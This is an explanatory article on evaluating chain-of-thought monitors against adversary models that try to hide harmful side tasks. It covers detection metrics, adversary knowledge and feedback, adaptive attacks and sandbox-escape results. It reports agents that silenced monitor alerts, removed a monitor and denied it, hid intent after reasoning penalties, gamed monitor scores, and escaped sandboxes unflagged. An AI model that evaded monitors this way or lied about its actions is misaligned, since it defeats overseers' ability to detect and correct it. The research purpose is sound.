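# Testing chain-of-thought monitors against models told or trained to evade them

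## What is a chain-of-thought monitor, and why test it against a model that tries to hide?

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually a language model, that reads the reasoning another AI model writes while it works and flags signs of misbehaviour. AI companies use these monitors mainly on agents, which are models that write code, run programs and send messages over long tasks with little human attention. To learn how often a monitor would fail, testers give a model a harmful goal, usually with instructions or training to hide it, and count how many attempts the monitor flags. The resulting percentage is rather hard to interpret because it depends on the staged attempts as much as on the monitor.

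### What the monitor reads, and why

The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before or between its actions and answers. A model repairing a broken program might write out where the fault could be, open a file, then write about what the file contained. The software around the agent records its messages, reasoning, actions and tool results in a transcript, and a monitor may receive all or only part of it. An action-only monitor sees what the agent did but not its chain of thought. A chain-of-thought monitor normally sees both, which is how *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines it. This position paper, by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is the usual starting point for the case that the reasoning is worth reading.

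Developers train reasoning models by rewarding good final results, and in the simplest version the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning that led to them. A model would lose reward for admitting in its answer that it cheated, but not necessarily for planning the cheating in its reasoning. So the reasoning may still contain information that training has removed from the model's answers, including an intent to misbehave.

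Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the relevant thoughts to appear in the text. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, which passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as text and reads it in again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to run through the written reasoning, which serves as working memory. If the most serious harms require long planning, some of that planning must appear there. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their thoughts even on tasks they could do without this.

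The evidence so far is encouraging. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) described models that stated openly in their reasoning that they were about to subvert a task, and a second model that could detect this. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later evaluation study, found that chain-of-thought monitoring outperformed monitoring actions alone in practical settings. It also rated leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. Monitorability here means how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's behaviour from the information available to it.

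Korbak and colleagues concede that it is unclear how much of the success in such examples comes from necessity (the model has to write out its reasoning to do the task) and how much from propensity (it tends to do so anyway). A propensity to think aloud can disappear once something discourages it. Necessity is more reliable, but it guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning is written down, and the incriminating part might not be included.

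The same paper called the opportunity fragile, and named four pressures that could end it:

- Much more training on results alone might let the reasoning drift away from readable language, since nothing in the reward keeps it readable.
- Developers might reward the reasoning directly, for being short or inoffensive, say. OpenAI had already tried penalising models for thoughts about cheating. Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the models learned to hide their intent.
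- Rewards on the final answer can leak into the reasoning, because the same network writes both.
- New architectures might reason in internal numbers and write nothing down.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives the same warning and lists commercial pressure as a threat, along with technical change.

### From a score to a flag

The monitor receives a transcript and instructions on what counts as misbehaviour, and returns a score for how suspicious the transcript looks. Transcripts that score at or above a chosen threshold are flagged. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests from 2025 in which scores ran up to 100 and an agent evaded the monitor if it completed its harmful task with a score under 80. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms.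 The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if a flag only makes the model try the step again. False alarms are a bigger problem when a person has to review every flag.

Three rates describe the result. Suppose testers run a monitor over 1,100 transcripts and know that 100 of them are harmful (the counts are invented):

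| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless transcripts | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, here 80%. The miss rate, which papers usually call the false negative rate, is the share of harmful transcripts that it misses, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

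None of the three depends on how common misbehaviour is, but the share of flags that are right does. In the table, 80 of the 90 flags are right. If the same monitor, at the same threshold, read a million transcripts of ordinary work in deployment, and one in 10,000 were harmful, it would flag 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

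If *p* is the share of transcripts that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are genuine is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, this share depends mainly on the false positive rate. Raising recall to 100% in the example would lift it only from 0.8% to 1%. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,500.

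People can't read every flag when a monitor raises thousands. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a typical pipeline at an AI lab in which an automated stage filters and summarises the monitor's flags, and a small team then reviews roughly tens of cases a week. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, ranging from probes of the model's internal activity to automated investigations, in addition to the human response. Any filter that removes false alarms can also remove real ones, so the recall of the monitor alone is an upper limit on the share of harmful runs it can bring to a person's attention.

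### Why ordinary traffic cannot settle recall

A company can roughly estimate a monitor's false positive rate from daily traffic, because nearly all of that traffic is harmless. Recall is harder to estimate because its denominator is every harmful transcript, including the ones nobody found.

Suppose a company has recorded 20 incidents and its monitor flags all of them. The monitor's apparent recall is 100%, but if it and the staff both missed another 30 harmful runs, its true recall is 40%. The 20 records would be the same in either case. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* raises this objection to OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. That result is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. Research datasets have a similar bias. When METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,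 assembled a dataset of agent misbehaviour, it found the unprompted examples through anomalous scores, keyword searches and manual review, so misbehaviour that left no unusual score or telltale word was less likely to be included.

Auditing a random sample of transcripts would in principle remove the bias, but it would take too long. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 transcripts to come across ten harmful ones. Human annotators in SHADE-Arena spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript, and at that pace the audit would take about 170,000 hours. The annotators also weren't especially accurate. The chance that they rated a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The best AI monitor in the same tests reached 0.87, but when set to catch most sabotage, it would still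 have wrongly flagged more than one in five harmless actions.

Even a perfect record of past incidents would provide little evidence of how well a monitor catches a model that is careful about what it writes. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealment, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. Catching these cases shows that a monitor can recognise misbehaviour in plain view, but Korbak and colleagues suggest that most of the risk may lie with an adversary, human or AI, that is trying to evade the monitor.

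### The staged test in outline

In a staged test, testers produce the harmful transcripts themselves, so they know how many there are for the monitor to catch. They pair a main task, an ordinary job a user might request, with a side task, a harmful goal the agent could pursue in the same environment, such as stealing an access key it finds while working. SHADE-Arena has 17 such pairs, with automatic checks for whether the agent completed each task.

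A test adversary then attempts both tasks. A test adversary is any procedure the testers use to produce harmful transcripts, from giving a model a bare instruction to training one for the purpose. For comparison, the testers also collect harmless transcripts from agents that have only the main task. The monitor scores all the transcripts without labels, and the testers count how many it flags in each group. These counts give the monitor's recall and false positive rate, with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of transcripts grows.

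When plotting detections against false alarms, SHADE-Arena counts as harmful only the attacks in which the side task succeeded, because a failed attempt gives a monitor little to detect. In its headline results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 27% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15%, where success meant finishing the main task, finishing the side task and evading the monitor, all in one run. Many of the other attempts failed through the agent's own blunders, such as mentioning the secret goal in a public message, so the failure rates of 73% and 85% are not the monitor's detection rates.

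SHADE-Arena also shows why the adversary should have a reason to hide its thoughts as well as its actions. The agents planned in a private scratchpad, and detection was nearly perfect when a monitor could read it. But the scratchpad was supposed to be private, so the agents had no reason to guard what they wrote. Only a test against a model that knows about the monitor, or has been trained to evade it, can measure whether detection stays near perfect.

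### Hiding is one of four ways past a monitoring system

Whether a company would notice a misbehaving agent depends on which agents it monitors and on whether an agent can break the monitoring system, hide from a monitor that is working as intended, or get past the human reviewers. Recall on staged attempts shows whether an agent can hide from a working monitor. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) similarly lists monitors' coverage and their ability to detect misbehaviour as separate claims for outside evaluators to check.

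Even an excellent monitor will miss misbehavior in activity it doesn't run on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that internal OpenAI models caused a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, and that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not catch it because they did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. METR has estimated that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

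*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on a three-week pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, that found new vulnerabilities. According to CNA, one was an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions from monitoring. An agent can also weaken monitoring without setting out to attack it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two OpenAI agents that weakened their own oversight during routine engineering work. One silenced the alerts, so the monitor kept recording findings but no human received them, and high recall doesn't help in that case. The other removed a monitor and denied it when the user asked.

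Human reviewers are the last check. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of staged attacks that the pipeline sends to human review, and the share of these that reviewers escalate. Separate numbers are useful because the losses at each stage compound. If a company monitors 90% of its traffic, its pipeline sends 80% of the harmful transcripts in that traffic to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 70% of what they receive, then they escalate only about half of all harmful transcripts. This assumes that misbehaviour is no more common in the unmonitored 10%, but an agent that can choose when to misbehave would have good reason to do it there.

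## What may the adversary in a test know and do?

Testers can give the adversary model only a harmful task, or they can also describe the monitor to it, let it practice for weeks and retrain its weights. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) changed only the adversary in a test of a monitor that OpenAI had used in production, and the miss rate varied enough to change the verdict on the monitor.

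A test can grant an adversary most of these powers separately. Griffin and colleagues, for instance, had read the real monitor's instructions but never used that monitor to score attempts while developing their adversaries. The table lists the main choices, the real situation each represents, and how to interpret the result.

| Choice | Real situation it stands for | High recall would mean | Low recall would mean |
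|---|---|---|---|
| What is the adversary's goal? | A model set on one harmful outcome, such as weakening security controls | The monitor recognises that kind of deliberate harm, though perhaps no other | The monitor misses that kind of harm when a model pursues it on purpose |
| Does it know that a monitor is watching? | A model that has heard about the monitoring or inferred it | Detection doesn't depend on the model being careless | The monitor may catch only models that think nobody is reading |
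| Does it know what the monitor looks for? | A deployed model that has read public descriptions of the monitor, or found its instructions in company files | The monitor would probably survive a leak | The monitor works only while its details stay secret, if then |
| Do testers tell it to hide? | A model with its own reasons for hiding | The model hides badly, or it didn't really try | The model could hide if it wanted to, which leaves open whether it would |
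| Does it get feedback from a stand-in monitor? | A model that can rehearse against something similar, such as a copy of itself | What fools the stand-in doesn't fool the real monitor | An adversary can prepare without access to the real monitor |
| Does it get feedback from the real monitor? | A model whose training reward includes the monitor's score | Strong evidence for the monitor, if the search was thorough | The monitor has weak spots, but finding them may take access that no deployed model has |
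| Do testers change its weights? | A model whose ordinary training happened to reward evasion | Even a specialist in evasion fails, if the training worked | A retrained version can evade, and the deployed version may or may not be able to |
| Can it choose when to act? | An agent that works for months and waits for a good opening | The monitor has few weak spots that the agent can recognise | Recall averaged over forced attempts is too optimistic |
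| How many attempts does it have? | Many copies at work, or failures that nobody notices | The monitor holds up against an adversary that keeps trying | One success is likely sooner or later, even if the monitor catches most attempts |

### Goal, knowledge and instructions

Staged tests usually have the adversary pursue a harmful goal on purpose, but monitors are meant to catch more than deliberate harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things monitoring should detect. A model that misreads its instructions is not planning to deceive, so its reasoning may look entirely innocent, and a monitor that is very good at recognising deliberate scheming could still miss the mistake.

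An agent may know that it is being monitored without knowing what the monitor flags. Even that limited knowledge matters. Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* that the agent's awareness of monitoring affected detection more than the monitor's awareness of the agent did.

Detailed knowledge of a monitor can be easy to obtain. OpenAI described its monitoring in a public blog post on October 29, 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* repeats what the reviewing model looks for (deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations) and roughly how often it checks. Any model trained on web pages from after that date could have learned these details. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warned that if an agent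 that keeps learning got such information, it might optimise against its monitor.

Testers can't wait for a model that hides its actions of its own accord, so they instruct one to. These instructions vary in strength. Griffin and colleagues' simplest adversary was told to keep its side task from the user but wasn't told to disguise its actions. A monitor's high recall is ambiguous in such a test, because the model may have hidden as well as it could or may not have tried hard. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that a model is safe to deploy, therefore requires testers to draw out the model's full ability, which includes ruling out sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

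### Feedback, timing and repeated attempts

Feedback lets an adversary improve, and more detailed feedback helps it improve faster. An adversary might learn only whether the monitor flagged an attempt, or it might also see the suspicion score and the monitor's written reasons. A stand-in monitor can supply all of this without showing the adversary any output from the real one. If an adversary developed this way evades the real monitor, as some did in Griffin and colleagues' tests, unrealistic access to that monitor's verdicts can't explain the miss.

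A developer can accidentally give the adversary feedback from the real monitor, even though this sounds like the least realistic assumption. If the monitor's score is part of the reward, training pushes the model towards whatever the monitor lets through. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports experiments of this kind in which monitor scores were at or near their minimum while the models kept cheating at their tasks, although nobody had set out to train evasion. An adversary with retrained weights and real feedback can therefore represent a careless training run, even if no model is scheming.

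Timing is harder to test, because testers generally have the adversary attack in every environment it enters, whereas a deployed model could wait. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* points out that a model might judge an opening not worth the risk, or might act on good openings only once in 10,000 times. Choosing when to attack can make an attempt harder to catch, though merely attacking less often does not. One of the strongest adversaries in Griffin and colleagues' tests escaped the monitor about three times in four on one side task and almost never on three others. The monitor missed about 23% of its attacks on average, so an agent that could tell these tasks apart and was free to choose among them would escape more than three times as often as that average suggests.

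Repeated attempts matter most when a failed attempt has no consequences. If a monitor's recall is *r* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is 1 − *r*<sup>*k*</sup>. At 99% recall, 100 attempts would give the adversary a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the company shuts the agent down at the first flag, the chance is only 1%, because the first attempt has to succeed. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* predicts that most failed attempts will be discovered, but says they could go unnoticed for a long time in a system that handles suspicious behaviour automatically, without human audits.

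### Why testers assume that the adversary knows the defence

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Security engineers still follow this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, which the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened to "the enemy knows the system". A design is hard to keep secret because many people work with it for years, and it is hard to replace once it gets out, whereas a key is easy to change. Also, if a system has only faced attackers who didn't understand it, its good record could be due to a strong design or to a secret that nobody has discovered yet.

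The design of a chain-of-thought monitor can leak, and the monitor has little that works like a cryptographic key, which can stay secret even when the design is known. Agents inside an AI company may even work on the code that runs the monitor, as did the two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring. Random selection is the closest thing to a key. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity cleared by its first automated screen for further review, and an agent that knows this still can't tell whether its own run will be selected.

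Machine learning researchers were slow to adopt Kerckhoffs's principle, that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. They came to it mostly through work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers would publish a defence that had held against existing attacks, and others would soon break it with variants of those attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore called for adaptive attacks, which are built after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker may adapt to the change.

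The same paper recommended running many attacks and scoring the defence on each image against the attack that worked best on it. Suppose three adversaries each evade a monitor on 10 of 100 tasks, with no overlap. The monitor has 90% recall against each adversary alone, but its recall would fall to 70% against an adversary that used the most effective of the three approaches on each task.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and told researchers to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had all attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so the attackers had to tune their approach to each defence.

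Researchers then had to relearn this lesson for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get forbidden output) and prompt injections (malicious instructions planted in text that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and human attackers, recruited through a competition with over 500 participants, succeeded in every scenario they tried. Developers have begun to test their own defences this way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind ran on its own defences to avoid relying on secrecy about how they work.

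These defences protect models from malicious users and documents, so nobody should assume the 90% figure applies to monitors. However, the original teams tested their defences with weak attacks and concluded that the defences were strong, and a monitor's developer can easily make the same mistake.

### The case for a weaker adversary

Security researchers can reasonably assume a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues give theirs ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. For a monitor, that difficulty matters a great deal, because an agent in deployment would probably have to practise in runs that the monitor reads, whereas a person attacking a chatbot can practise for a week and come back.

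AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* describes an automated search for attacks on monitors and acknowledges that the search uses the monitor's feedback in ways a deployed agent couldn't. AISI treats it as an open question how closely a simulated attacker's powers should match those of real agents. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* lists other advantages that testers have, namely knowledge of the company's security protocols, tools such as a search engine, and help from weaker AI systems that the testers trust. It counts these as reasons to believe a high recall, since a model without them would presumably do worse than the testers did. They also make a low recall harder to interpret, because the same model might never find the attacks that the testers found.

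Software that detects network intrusions offers a precedent. Researchers have often tested it against attackers who use the detector's internal mathematics to work out which changes to their traffic will evade it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) objects that real attackers have no such access, and cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who noted that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using the technique in a real intrusion. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the detector are the more practical threat. The lack of evidence means slightly less than it seems to, because the most successful intrusions go unrecorded, but it does suggest that a field can work for years on defenses against an attacker who may not exist.

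The strongest test adversary also has a fixed intention to deceive, which real agents may lack. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI can't yet say whether the two agents that weakened their monitoring misunderstood why it mattered or tend to evade it. If they misunderstood, an adversary that carefully conceals a plan is a poor model of what happened.

If deployed models know less than test adversaries do, developers have some reason to keep it that way. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* recommends keeping the details of safeguards secret from AI systems and stopping copies of a model from sharing what they learn about the safeguards. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the monitor doesn't depend on secrecy to work. If testers measure recall against an uninformed adversary and the company then publishes how its monitor works, the result may overstate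 recall against models that have learned about the monitor.

The strongest combination of assumptions may well describe no real adversary, but this objection applies most strongly to unlimited feedback from the real monitor. It applies much less to knowledge of the monitor, which companies publish, or to stand-ins for it. According to AISI, developers often have one copy of a model oversee another, and an agent in that position may be able to guess from its own judgement what its monitor will notice. AISI also expects that agents may soon be better than human experts at producing attacks that get past monitors, in which case even a very determined human adversary would be too weak a test.

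Testers could settle what the adversary may know and do before they run a test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* proposes a procedure in which a red team suggests an attack on the safeguards, a blue team defending them can object that the attack is unfair, and a judge decides. This has rarely been tried in practice, but it would at least force both teams to state their assumptions.

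### What a model could do, and what it is likely to do

Much of the disagreement about adversaries arises because people want to know different things. In earlier staged tests, including some by members of Griffin and colleagues' team, testers were unsure whether a model was trying to subvert its oversight, so they assumed that it was and measured what it could get away with. Griffin and colleagues start with a model whose weights are known and fixed but whose behaviour in deployment is uncertain. They want to know the probability that, if the agent were deployed, the monitor would fail to flag the transcript containing its first dangerous action. That failure counts whether or not the model intended harm.

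The difference is easy to write down. Let *m*(*b*) be the monitor's miss rate on a kind of dangerous behaviour *b*. Testers who care about capability look for the largest *m*(*b*) among all the behaviours that the model could carry out. Testers who care about likely behaviour need an average, Σ *p*(*b*)*m*(*b*), where *p*(*b*) is the probability that the model's first dangerous action is of kind *b*. With invented numbers:

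| Kind of dangerous behaviour | Share of first dangerous actions | Miss rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mistake | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Overstepping, with an innocent-sounding justification | 25% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Careful concealment | 5% | 60% | 3.0% |

For the same model and monitor, the capability figure is 60% and the behavioural figure is 9.4%. More than half of the expected misses come from overstepping, which an adversary told to conceal sabotage might never do.

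Testers who want to measure capability need one very strong adversary. It should know the defence, have a reason to hide, and have at least as much skill and opportunity as the deployed model would, but its behaviour doesn't have to be likely. Testers who want to estimate likely behaviour need a mix of adversaries, including agents that have convinced themselves they have permission, with each kind roughly as common as it would be in deployment. If most real misbehaviour is clumsy, making every adversary better at hiding would make the estimate less accurate.

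The capability test doesn't cover both purposes, because testers have found the maximum only over the adversaries they tried. Only a maximum over everything the model might do, including things that no one would choose as a strategy for evasion, is guaranteed to be at least as high as the average. Griffin and colleagues describe a real incident in which an agent kept asserting that its environment was a simulation, which helped persuade a monitor that real harmful actions were acceptable. They know of no published test adversary that had produced that kind of reasoning.

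The behavioural figure has a different weakness, which is that nobody knows *p*(*b*) before deployment, and Griffin and colleagues don't claim to. Their adversaries all pursue side tasks that the testers chose, so treating the results as an estimate of real misses requires a legitimacy argument, an explicit case for why results on staged attempts support a claim about deployment. A company that worries mainly about a single catastrophic act of sabotage might reasonably prefer the capability test, because careful concealment is the row of the table that matters most to it, and the 5% in that row is probably the number it is least able to estimate.

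## How is a detection rate calculated, and how uncertain is it?

Once testers have an adversary, they have to decide which of its attempts to count. The usual practice is to count only the attempts that worked. Griffin and colleagues, for example, define the miss rate as the probability that the monitor doesn't flag a transcript, given that the agent completed the side task:

miss rate = unflagged successes ÷ all successes

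In their main results, it makes no difference whether the agent also finished the main task. Because a language model can reach different verdicts on the same text, they had the monitor read each transcript more than once and counted the share of readings without a flag. If the monitor flags a transcript in two of three readings, that transcript counts as a third of a miss.

### What happens to failed attempts

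Testers leave out failures because counting an unflagged one as a miss would make the monitor look worse just because the agent was clumsy.

The miss rate doesn't measure how well a monitor catches harms that the adversary can't carry out. In a set of software environments called LinuxArena, one of Griffin and colleagues' side tasks was to steal a model's weights. Three of their adversaries tried this 222 times in total and never succeeded. The average miss rates for LinuxArena therefore leave out weight theft, although it is one of the things an AI company would most want its monitor to catch. If a more capable agent could steal the weights, these averages would not show how often the monitor would miss it.

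Counting only successes also lets the test team improve its score without getting better at evasion. Suppose an adversary completes the side task in 150 of 200 attempts, and the monitor misses 30 of those 150, for a miss rate of 20%. The team then changes the adversary so that it makes a deliberate mistake at the last moment in 60 of the 120 successful attempts that the monitor would have caught. That leaves 90 successes and the same 30 misses, so the miss rate rises to 33% even though the monitor misses no more attacks than before.

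Griffin and colleagues point out this incentive and offer a stricter measure, which divides unflagged successes by the sum of all successes and flagged failures. In the example it is 30/170, or about 18%, both before and after the change, because the 60 spoiled attempts stay in the denominator. The effect on their own data was fairly small. The stricter measure lowered one adversary's miss rate from 6.4% to 5.4% and another's from 20.8% to 17.5%.

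A higher score from failing on purpose isn't always an artefact. If the agent backs out early enough to leave nothing worth flagging, the stricter measure also rises, to 30/110 (27%). That rise is appropriate because a deployed agent that drops the plans it expects to be caught at is harder to catch.

Several other measures are possible with the same 200 attempts. The table is based on the counts from before the team changed the adversary, and on the assumption that the agent also finished the main task in 24 of the 30 unflagged successes.

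| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate given side-task success | 30/150 | 20% | If the agent does the harm, how often does the monitor miss it? |
| Stricter miss rate | 30/170 | 18% | Among attempts that either do the harm or raise a flag, how many do the harm unflagged? |
| Unflagged successes among all attempts | 30/200 | 15% | If the agent tries, how often does it get away with the harm? |
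| Unflagged successes in both tasks, among all attempts | 24/200 | 12% | How often does it get away with the harm and also deliver the work the user asked for? |
| Unflagged attempts of any kind | 60/200 | 30% | How often does an attempt raise no flag, whether or not it works? |

A measure that also requires success in the main task makes sense if someone would investigate a job that came back broken. But it depends on the agent's competence as well as the monitor's, so an agent that is bad at its ordinary work would score low even with a useless monitor. Measures that use all attempts have the same problem, so they are better suited to estimating the risk from a particular agent than to judging a monitor that will later watch other agents. The miss rate given success is the most direct measure of the monitor alone, as long as testers also publish how many attempts failed and how many of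 those were flagged.

### Refusals and the December 2026 sandbox result

Models sometimes refuse the side task outright, so testers must decide whether to count the refusal as an attempt. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. In one of AISI's tests, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions.

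The figures for this test come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its test runs.

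Out of 100 runs, the model would refuse about 64 and attempt 36, and about 16 would end in an unflagged escape (0.36 × 0.45 = 0.16). The 16% is approximate because the refusal rate in the weakest sandbox may have differed from the overall rate.

The 16% is roughly how often this model, told to escape under these conditions, would do so unflagged. The 45% is how often it would do so once it had decided to try. The 45% is more useful for judging a monitor, because the 16% also counts runs in which the model refused, and those reflect the model's restraint rather than the monitor's performance. It is also unclear whether that restraint would carry over to deployment, because a model that tries to escape on its own initiative has no instruction to refuse.

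These numbers don't show what would have happened if the model had attempted the runs it refused. It may have refused the most blatant cases, which a monitor would have caught easily, or the ones it was best at. The overall share of unflagged escapes would still be 16% if all the refused runs had ended in detection or failure, and 80% if they had all ended in unflagged escapes.

Refusals also complicate the comparison with earlier models. If an earlier model never refused and escaped unflagged in 14% of its attempts, its rate across all runs would also be 14%, about the same as Mythos 5.2's. The increase from under 15% to 45% of attempts is evidence that the newer model is better at escaping unflagged when it tries. Whether unflagged escapes also became more common per run depends on how often the earlier models refused.

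The denominator of the 45% includes attempts in which the model failed to escape, so the figure isn't a miss rate in the usual sense. The other 55% combines failed escapes with escapes that the monitor flagged. If some attempts failed, the monitor missed more than 45% of successful escapes, and its recall was below 55%. The monitor also couldn't read the model's reasoning, and the figure comes from the sandbox that was easiest to escape. 凤凰网科技 adds that the monitor caught nearly all the cases in which escaping required the most complex actions.

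### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so a recall figure means little unless it is reported with the false positive rate at the same threshold.

Suppose monitor A flags 95% of harmful transcripts and 10% of harmless ones, while monitor B flags 80% and 0.5%. To compare them fairly, testers first choose a false positive rate they can accept, often 1%. They run each monitor on the same 1,000 harmless transcripts and set its threshold so that it flags only the ten with the highest scores. The thresholds can differ, say 90 for A and 70 for B, because the monitors' scores aren't on a common scale. Testers then apply each threshold to the harmful transcripts, where A's recall might turn out to be 60% and B's 84%.

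The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports a result in this form from AISI's Async Control study, in which one team improved a monitor over three rounds while another team attacked it. At a 1% false positive rate, the final monitor missed 6% of attacks, down from 67% for the first-round monitor. Because the false positive rate was held at 1%, the monitor can't have improved just by flagging more of everything.

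*Monitoring Monitorability* instead combines both kinds of error into one score by multiplying recall by the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), and one that flags everything scores zero. A single score makes it easier to compare many models, but it hides the balance between missed cases and false alarms, which matters most in deployment. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate scores 0.79, and so does one with 99% recall and a 20% false positive rate. On a million harmless transcripts, the first would raise 10,000 false alarms and the second 200,000.

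The false positive rate has a margin of error too. If testers set the threshold using only 200 harmless transcripts, a 1% rate means two flagged transcripts, and the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The harmless transcripts also need to resemble the work the monitor will be used on, because a threshold that produces a 1% false positive rate on short, tidy tasks may produce a much higher rate on long, messy ones.

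Reducing false positives usually lowers recall. AISI repeatedly revised a monitor that detects cheating in its evaluations to reduce false positives, then estimated the monitor's miss rate on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor could still miss some cheating, AISI presented its counts as lower bounds.

Testers do not need to match false positive rates if they keep the monitor and its threshold the same and change only the adversary. Griffin and colleagues did this, so their miss rates can be compared with one another. Comparing them with another monitor's miss rate would require knowing both monitors' false positive rates.

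### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose that a monitor flags all 300 successful attacks in a test. Its measured miss rate is zero, but it could still miss some attacks and have been lucky this time. If its true miss rate is *m* and the transcripts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* transcripts is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

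*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

With 300 transcripts this is just under 1%. Dividing three by the number of transcripts, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer.

Transcripts from a staged test are rarely independent, however. Testers usually run the same adversary many times on each task, and it tends to do similar things each time. If the monitor catches the first attempt to switch off a particular security setting, it will probably catch the next nine. In the extreme case, 300 transcripts come from ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and all ten attempts at a task have the same outcome. The testers then have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

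Most tests fall between these extremes. A standard approximation uses the correlation *ρ* between outcomes on the same task, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With *k* transcripts per task, *n* transcripts give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.3 in the example, the 300 transcripts are equivalent to about 81 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 3.6%.

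A test with no misses can't show how large *ρ* is, because every outcome is the same. Testers have to estimate *ρ* from another test in which the monitor missed some attacks, or report the bound for both extremes of *ρ*.

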